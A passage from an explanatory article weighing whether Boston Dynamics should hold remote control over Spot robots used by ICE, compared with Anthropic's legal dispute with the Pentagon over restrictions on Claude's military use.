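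Beryl Lipton of the EFF told Kelly that people can't rely on a company's goodwill to govern police technology. She compared robots to guns, which are subject to rules no matter who makes them. Boston Dynamics mostly agrees. In the blog post, the company conceded that its commitment is "not enough to fully address all the potential risks" and called on policymakers to prohibit misuse.

### Would a stronger off switch help?

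Boston Dynamics could give itself more control without a constant connection to its robots. For example, it could issue licences that expire every few months unless the company renews them, so that even an offline robot would eventually stop working. ICE would then have a reason to keep its use policy up to date. But a missed renewal could leave a bomb squad without a working robot when it needed one. An instant remote shutdown would be worse, because Spot collapses when its motors lose power and hackers might learn to trigger the shutdown.

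The government might also refuse to buy from a supplier with that much control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The firm noted that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Boston Dynamics differs from Anthropic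 because it sells a machine that the buyer owns and can run offline. Apart from the ban on weapons, its limits also largely follow existing law, while Anthropic wanted to rule out uses that the government might consider lawful. ICE hasn't publicly objected to Boston Dynamics' terms, perhaps because they restrict it so little. If the company could switch off robots in the field, government lawyers would have much more reason to treat it like Anthropic.
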